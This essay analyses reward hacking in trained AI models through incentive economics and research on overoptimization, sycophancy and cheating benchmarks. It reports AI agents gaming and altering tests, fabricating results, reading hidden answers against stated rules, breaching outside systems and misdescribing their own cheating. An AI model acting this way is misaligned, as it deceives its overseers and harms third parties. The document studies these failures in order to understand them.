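Suppose the district notices that pupils know less than their scores suggest, and concludes that the test is missing part of the syllabus. It adds another test of both subjects and pays 0.5 per point on that too. The teacher keeps both sets of papers in the same cupboard, and can alter both with the same effort as altering one. Each unit of teaching or tampering now earns twice as much as before. The teacher teaches one unit of each subject, but also supplies 1.41 units of tampering. The value rises from 1 to 2, while the cost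 of effort rises from 0.5 to 2, so the surplus falls to zero.

Both tests read 4, twice the true value. Because they agree, the district may think each confirms the other. Supervising the original test would have cost less than writing a new one.

The opposite mistake can also do harm. A district that suspects cheating may audit a science test, find that every answer is genuine, and raise the bonus because it now trusts the scores. If its teachers already spend five of the week's ten hours on theory, as in the earlier laboratory example, the larger bonus could push that to nine. The value would fall from 5 to 3, and the next audit would again find no cheating.

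## Sorting reward hacking in trained AI systems

Reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well without doing what its designers wanted, can be neglect or manipulation. Which of them training produces depends partly on what takes the place of the economists' cost of effort, ½(a₁² + a₂² + …). For a person, this cost limits manipulation. A teacher who alters answer sheets eventually stops because each further sheet takes more effort than its points are worth. The cost has no obvious meaning for a trained AI model, which doesn't get tired, and without some such cost the economists' formulas would predict unlimited amounts of every action that raises the score.

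### What takes the place of effort

One candidate is the length of the output. If a model can write only 300 words about a user's essay and uses 100 of them for praise, it has 200 left for the mistakes. Praise and criticism then compete for words as arithmetic and science compete for time in a teacher's week. Without a length limit, the praise displaces nothing and only takes up the reader's time.

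For an agent that works through a long task with tools, the equivalent limits are computing time, memory and access to tools. In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su (2026) tested two language models on 60 personal-assistant tasks, in 240 runs. Motivational wording in the prompt had no detectable effect on success. Changing the resources allocated to each task raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. The experiment was small and measured success rather than cheating, but it suggests that a trained model is more likely to be limited by computation than by motivation. Su's theory still includes a quadratic cost of effort, which the experiment doesn't test.

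Training also moves a model only a limited distance from where it started. Researchers measure this distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities the model gives to its possible outputs before and after training. If a model flatters the user in half of its answers, making it do so in every answer takes a divergence of ln 2, or about 0.7. If it started by flattering the user in only one answer in a million, getting it to that point would take ln 1,000,000, or about 13.8.

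For small changes, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the change, like the economists' cost of effort. Many training methods subtract a penalty proportional to the divergence from the reward. If c is the weight of the penalty and the list a now stands for changes in the model's behaviour, suitably scaled, training maximizes roughly

g·a − ½c(a₁² + a₂² + …)

The result is a = g/c, the agent's choice in the linear model when the incentive strength is 1/c. A weaker penalty therefore corresponds to a stronger incentive.

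A model must also try a behaviour before training can reinforce it. If a model tampers with its tests once in a million attempts and a training run consists of 10,000 attempts, there is about a 1% chance that tampering occurs and earns a reward. If a more capable model tampers once in a thousand attempts, it will do so about ten times, and each success makes the next more likely. Discovery therefore works like a fixed cost of manipulation, which can keep an agent honest up to a threshold. But once the model has learned the exploit in training, it can repeat it without having to discover it again. Copying a hidden answer may even take less computation than working one out.

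### Why training under-supplies what nobody scores

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang build a theory on the limited budget. They start from five axioms:

- the quality of an output has several dimensions, such as accuracy and clarity;
- the evaluation covers fewer dimensions than there are;
- the agent responds to the evaluation;
- the agent has a finite budget to divide among the dimensions;
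- pairs of tools that work together add dimensions of their own, such as whether the agent passed the output of one tool correctly to the other.

The main result needs only the first four. Let wᵢ be the principal's weight on quality i and rᵢ the weight that the evaluation gives it. The agent behaves as if its own weight on the quality were

- λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ, if the evaluation covers it
- (1 − λ)wᵢ, if the evaluation omits it

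where λ, a number between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour. More effort always improves a quality, but by less and less.

The agent divides its budget so that a little more effort would be worth the same on every quality. Compared with the principal's ideal, the weight on each omitted quality is multiplied by 1 − λ, while the weight on each covered quality shrinks by less or grows. If an omitted quality got more effort than in the ideal division, every other quality would have to get more too, and the total would exceed the budget. So the omitted quality gets less, provided every quality gets some effort in both divisions.

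The proof works, and Wang and Huang acknowledge that its result is an instance of Holmstrom and Milgrom's. Their further claim that reward hacking is unavoidable under any finite evaluation is harder to accept. It rests on the argument that a single overall score covers only one dimension, however complex the reward model that produces it. One number can reflect many qualities at once. If the score equaled w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + …, where qᵢ is the amount of quality i, an agent that maximized it would supply exactly the ideal mix. In the linear model, too, a single measure loses nothing if it points in the same direction as the goal. The proof assumes, without showing, that reward models omit some qualities, though real ones surely do.

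The fifth axiom extends the argument to agents with many tools. If two fifths of all pairs of tools interact, an agent with 10 tools has at least 28 dimensions to check, and an agent with 100 tools has at least 2,080. If the designers can make only two checks per tool, coverage falls from at most 71% to at most 10%. Wang and Huang conclude that hacking becomes more severe without bound. That requires the loss to rise whenever coverage falls, but the result they cite shows only that there is some loss. They suggest a good test, which is to give the same model more tools and see whether its work gets worse on the dimensions that nobody evaluates.

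### When an index above 1 doesn't mean too much effort

For each quality, Wang and Huang define a distortion index, D, as the agent's weight divided by the principal's weight. They say a quality the evaluation covers gets more effort than the ideal if its index is above 1, and less if it is below 1. Designers can often compute how strongly a reward model responds to a quality, so they could use the index to predict problems before release.

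The rule fails in a simple case. Suppose the principal values three qualities equally, each with a weight of 1, and effort e spent on a quality produces √e of it. The evaluation drives half of the agent's behaviour (λ = 0.5). It gives the first quality a weight of 5 and the second a weight of 2, and omits the third.

| | First quality | Second quality | Third quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight in the evaluation | 5 | 2 | none |
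| Distortion index | 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Ideal share of the budget | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Actual share of the budget | 78% | 20% | 2% |

With this kind of production, effort is proportional to the square of the agent's weight, so the three qualities get effort in the ratio 9 : 2.25 : 0.25. The second quality has an index of 1.5 but gets only about 20% of the budget, because the first quality takes most of it. The correct cut-off here is the square root of the average squared index, about 1.96.

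The rule fails in the other direction too. If the evaluation covers only one of the three qualities and gives it a weight of 0.8, that quality has an index of 0.9 yet gets 62% of the budget.

The quality with the highest index always gets too much effort, for the same reason that the one with the lowest gets too little. Part of Wang and Huang's account of flattery therefore holds. In that account, a reward model trained on human preferences overrates user satisfaction compared with accuracy. If those are the only two qualities, the agent supplies too much satisfaction and too little accuracy. But if the reward model overrates a confident tone even more, the agent could supply too little satisfaction.

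Wang and Huang's other example is padding, where evaluators score longer answers higher but the principal prefers concise ones. Their index can't handle this case because it divides by zero if extra length is worth nothing to the principal, and their model requires every quality to have a positive weight. Like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot, Wang and Huang's agent can neglect valuable work but cannot take worthless actions.

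### From a Goodhart regime to a Campbell regime

Wang and Huang use the term "Goodhart regime" for cases where the evaluation is fixed and the agent moves effort from qualities the evaluation omits to qualities it covers. They conjecture that a sufficiently capable agent enters a "Campbell regime", in which it spends part of its budget on making its output harder to evaluate.

The reasoning is that productive work has diminishing returns. An agent uses the best opportunities first, so an agent with a large budget may gain more by weakening the evaluation than by doing more productive work. Above the threshold, a more capable agent might even leave the principal worse off. Wang and Huang say they have not proved any of this.

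The Goodhart regime is neglect, but the Campbell regime isn't the same as manipulation. The Campbell regime rests on the assumption that evaluators become less accurate as agents become more capable, even if no agent tries to mislead them. For example, a model might write an honest 400-page proof that its reviewers can't follow. The reviewers' scores become less accurate, but nobody has neglected any work or inflated a score.

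The definition also excludes editing the evaluator's code, a clear case of manipulation, even though Wang and Huang say earlier in their paper that this part will deal with agents that can modify their own evaluation system. Reading a hidden answer key doesn't fit either regime well, because the evaluator can still correctly check whether the answer is right.

Evidence about a capability threshold is mixed. The UK's AI Security Institute put five models from OpenAI and Anthropic through 475 cybersecurity test runs each. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the share of runs with attempted cheating ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The institute found no clear link between cheating and capability, and attributed much of the difference to how the developers trained the models. It considers its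 figures lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed some cases.

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang et al., 2026) compared models that were further apart. On matched tasks with planted opportunities to cheat, the older models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer opportunities than GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and took fewer of the ones they found. Yet Claude Opus 5.5, a recent and very capable model, had the lowest cheating rate in the main comparison. Capability seems to make more cheating possible without determining how much of it occurs. Neither study measured whether models make their work harder to evaluate, so Wang and Huang's threshold remains untested.

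### Reward models and the four variants in 2022

An older paper, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), is the best-known attempt to find the four Goodhart variants in trained models. It studied how the goal changes as training raises a reward model's score. Asking people to judge enough answers would have been expensive, so the researchers used a second reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in place of human judges. They treated its score as the goal and called it the gold score.

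This large model compared 100,000 pairs of answers. Smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, learned to predict its choices, and their scores served as the measure. Gao and colleagues then optimized a language model against a smaller reward model, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the reward model selects the one with the highest score.

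In both cases the gold score rose and then fell while the measure kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold score well:

- best-of-n sampling: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the initial gain, and β describes how soon the gain turns into a loss. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gold score in best-of-n sampling peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. It returns to its starting level when d reaches 5. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers and then checked it on samples of up to 60,000.

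Larger reward models had a smaller β. A larger language model gained less from the optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about the same. Adding a KL penalty had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

They interpreted the curves with Manheim and Garrabrant's taxonomy:

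- *Regressional*: part of the optimization selects for noise, so the gold score rises more slowly than the measure from the start. They see this in α.
- *Extremal*: training pushes the answers outside the range on which the reward model learned. They expected this to explain most of the fall in the gold score, and so most of β.
- *Causal*: the reward model rewards a feature, such as length, that goes with good answers only because both have a common cause. They expected this to look like the regressional effect.
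- *Adversarial*: the language model actively manipulates the reward model. They did not expect this, because the models were "not powerful enough".

These assignments are based on the shape of the curves, not on examining the answers. Long answers appear under both the extremal and the causal variant, and a falling gold score doesn't show which variant caused the fall, or whether the answers had lost something valuable or gained something worthless.

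The argument about the adversarial variant is also open to question, because Manheim and Garrabrant's cobra effect arguably covers any language model that training has pushed towards long answers, even if it cannot plan a strategy.

Gao and colleagues were right that models in 2022 could not deliberately attack their evaluators, and they warned that the curves might break down once models could. Later agents can inspect files and run code in the environments where they are evaluated. OpenAI now uses the term "reward-seeking" for a model that forms a representation of its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. In a September 2026 account of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic said its pre-release audits had not led it to expect such severe misalignment. It added that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance.

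### Flattery and padding

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The 2022 experiment by Gao and colleagues doesn't cover sycophancy, because it used a reward model in place of people and so couldn't show what happens when people themselves prefer the wrong answer. Gao and colleagues say the gap between what people choose and what they want is the main thing their experiment leaves out.

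Flattery is best classified as distortion. Agreeing with users has some value, because tact is useful and users are often right, but the reward gives it too much weight, which reduces accuracy. However, once further praise gives the user nothing, it is manipulation in the strict sense, as is a tenth lesson on how to guess in a multiple-choice test.

Padding follows the same pattern. Phan and colleagues cite a case in which Anthropic rolled back a training run after its agents had learned to game a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. A disclaimer can tell the user which figure to check, but the user will have trouble finding the one that matters among twenty.

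Phan and colleagues measure flattery by asking a model for the probability of an uncertain event, with and without a hint of what the user believes or has invested in. They divide the shift in the estimate by the largest possible shift in that direction. If the estimate moves from 60% to 64% for a user who hopes the event will happen, it has moved 4 of a possible 40 points, and the model scores 10. Their other nine categories record how often agents cheat, mostly by seeking out material that an honest worker would leave alone.

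| Model | Cheating rate, average of nine categories (%) | Flattery score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 | 10 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 42 | 16 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 52 | 9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79 | 35 |
| Grok 4.7 | 85 | 11 |

The two columns use different scales, but the models clearly rank differently in them. Grok 4.7 cheats the most and Claude Opus 5.5 the least, but both show similarly low levels of flattery. Across all nine models, the rank correlation is only about 0.4, which could easily be chance, so a designer can't infer one problem from the other.

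Flattery may itself be several behaviours. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) describes experiments that changed a language model's internal activity to alter how readily it gave in to the user. The paper reports that this did not affect the model's praise and hardly changed its agreement with users who were right.

It is also uncertain whether reward training causes flattery. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that one earlier study found flattery in models that had not yet had such training, while another could not reproduce the result on OpenAI's models. It attributes this conflict partly to the usual test. A model that changes its answer when the user objects may be deferring to the user, or it may have been unsure of the answer, and later training affects how firmly a model holds its answers much more than how strongly the user's opinion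 sways it. If some flattery comes from training on ordinary text, correcting the reward may not remove it.

### Hidden answers and altered scorers

Altering a test or a scorer is manipulation because it is the software equivalent of changing the answer key. Fabricating data is also manipulation. R&D World quotes OpenAI as acknowledging, in its documentation for GPT-5.6, "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results".

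Reading a hidden answer is harder to classify, because the user does get a correct answer. Phan and colleagues point out that consulting an existing proof may be entirely appropriate when someone just wants the proof. In an interview or a research assessment, the same act is cheating, because the goal is to learn what the agent can do and a copied proof doesn't show that. The entry in f depends on the purpose of the task, as it did for law schools that cut their intake.

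In one test, Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein as part of an assessment for a manager. After the checker rejected seven designs, the model found a colleague's submission. It wrote that it shouldn't look at or copy the work, but opened the file in its next action.

| Behaviour | What the user gets | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing too readily | Some tact, less accuracy | Distortion, mostly neglect |
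| Piling up disclaimers | A little information, then clutter | Distortion, then manipulation |
| Using a published solution in ordinary work | A working solution | Neither |
| Using a hidden answer in a test of ability | A correct answer but no evidence of ability | Manipulation |
| Altering a test or scorer | Nothing | Manipulation |
| Attacking an outside system to raise a score | Harm to others | Manipulation |

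The last row has real examples. Phan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI's agents, while being evaluated with reduced safeguards, compromised research infrastructure and then breached another company. OpenAI named reward gaming as a contributing factor. These actions have a negative entry in f, so they do harm well beyond producing a misleading score.

People who collect such cases don't require intent either. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that the AI Security Institute doesn't think the models are trying to deceive anyone. It defines cheating as going beyond what a task allows, or breaking a stated rule, to reach the goal by an unintended shortcut. Asking the models was a poor way to detect cheating, because they described their behaviour as wrong less than half the time.

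Cheating rates depend heavily on the setting. When Phan and colleagues ran Muse Spark 1.3 in general-purpose agent software instead of its developer's software, its average cheating rate rose from 41.6% to 96.6%. Telling agents not to cheat often reduced cheating but did not reliably prevent it, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more when instructed to submit its own work. In a chess task, changing one sentence about the opponents lowered the rates sharply. Phan and colleagues add that a low rate shows only that the agent did not take the opportunities to cheat that they had planted.

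Some differences between models appear in more than one test. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that the security company Gray Swan found reward hacking rates of 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. CheatBench also puts Claude Opus 5.5 far below the other two. Gray Swan's lowest rate was 0.8%, for GPT-6.2 Astra, but this came from only 25 scenarios.

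### How far cheating can move a measure

In June 2026, an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol showed how much a single number can depend on how evaluators treat manipulation. METR (2026), which tests what AI models can do, tried to estimate the model's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which the model succeeds half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same software, so METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

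| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, though both come from the same runs of the same model. A time horizon is especially sensitive to how cheating is treated because it depends on the longest tasks, and there are few of those. Suppose a model honestly solves every task of up to eight hours and cheats on every longer one. If the evaluator counts the cheating as failure, the horizon is a little above eight hours. If the evaluator counts it as success, nothing in the data shows where the model's ability ends. Leaving out the cheating attempts causes the same problem, and METR lost all its data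 on several informative long tasks this way.

METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement. The lowest comes from counting every task on which the model cheated as a failure, but the model might have solved some of them without cheating. Counting those tasks as successes gives the highest number, though cheating isn't evidence of skill. METR couldn't adjust the score downward because it couldn't tell how much the cheating had inflated it. It concluded instead from the long-term trend and from other test scores, which OpenAI supplied, that the model was not far beyond the best existing systems.

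The case also differs from the economists' model of a bonus, because METR doesn't reward an AI system for a longer horizon. The system presumably learned to cheat in training, where high scores earned a reward, and kept the habit in METR's test. Lowering the stakes of the test would therefore do little to reduce cheating, although METR thinks the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a system cheats.

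METR was somewhat reassured that the cheating was so visible. If later models cheated much less often, METR would worry that they had learned to evade detection.

### Does one kind of hacking lead to others?

A small exploit matters more if learning it makes a model behave badly elsewhere. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes reward hacking as "highly generalizable", but the results of individual experiments are more mixed.

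The clearest evidence is that models that learn one way of raising a score can go on to use others. Phan and colleagues cite *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a 2024 study by Denison and others, which found that rewarding simpler forms of gaming could lead models to tamper with the reward itself. They also cite a 2026 experiment in which Qi and others trained agents in deliberately vulnerable environments. In later simulated evaluations, the agents attacked third parties' systems to get higher rewards.

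Reward hacking could also spread more widely, to misbehaviour that earns no reward. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) looked for this in two OpenAI models, a version of o3-mini that hacked its rewards and a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on examples of reward hacking. The paper reports that reward hacking caused some misaligned behaviour, and it used three sets of questions to test for deception. But both models scored 0% on its main measure of misalignment. An internal feature that the researchers associate with a toxic persona was more active in the GPT-4o version than in the original model, so the training had some effect that the main measure did not detect.

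Less is known about flattery. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to be more sycophantic and found that this made them more sensitive to signs of an evaluation. The researchers suspect that some apparent scheming by AI models is an attempt to give safety researchers the interesting results they seem to expect. Sensitivity to an evaluation could make a model's test results a poorer guide to how it behaves in ordinary use, though it isn't itself misbehaviour.

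The same training can also affect the two kinds of hacking in opposite ways. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) finds that methods that train a model for consistent behaviour reliably suppress reward hacking, such as guessing test cases, but amplify flattery. The paper tentatively suggests that this is because flattering answers follow a rigid template of validation and praise, whereas the hacks vary about ten times as much by a KL measure. Consistency training removes the more varied behaviour and strengthens the more uniform one, so a designer who used it against manipulation could end up with a more sycophantic model.
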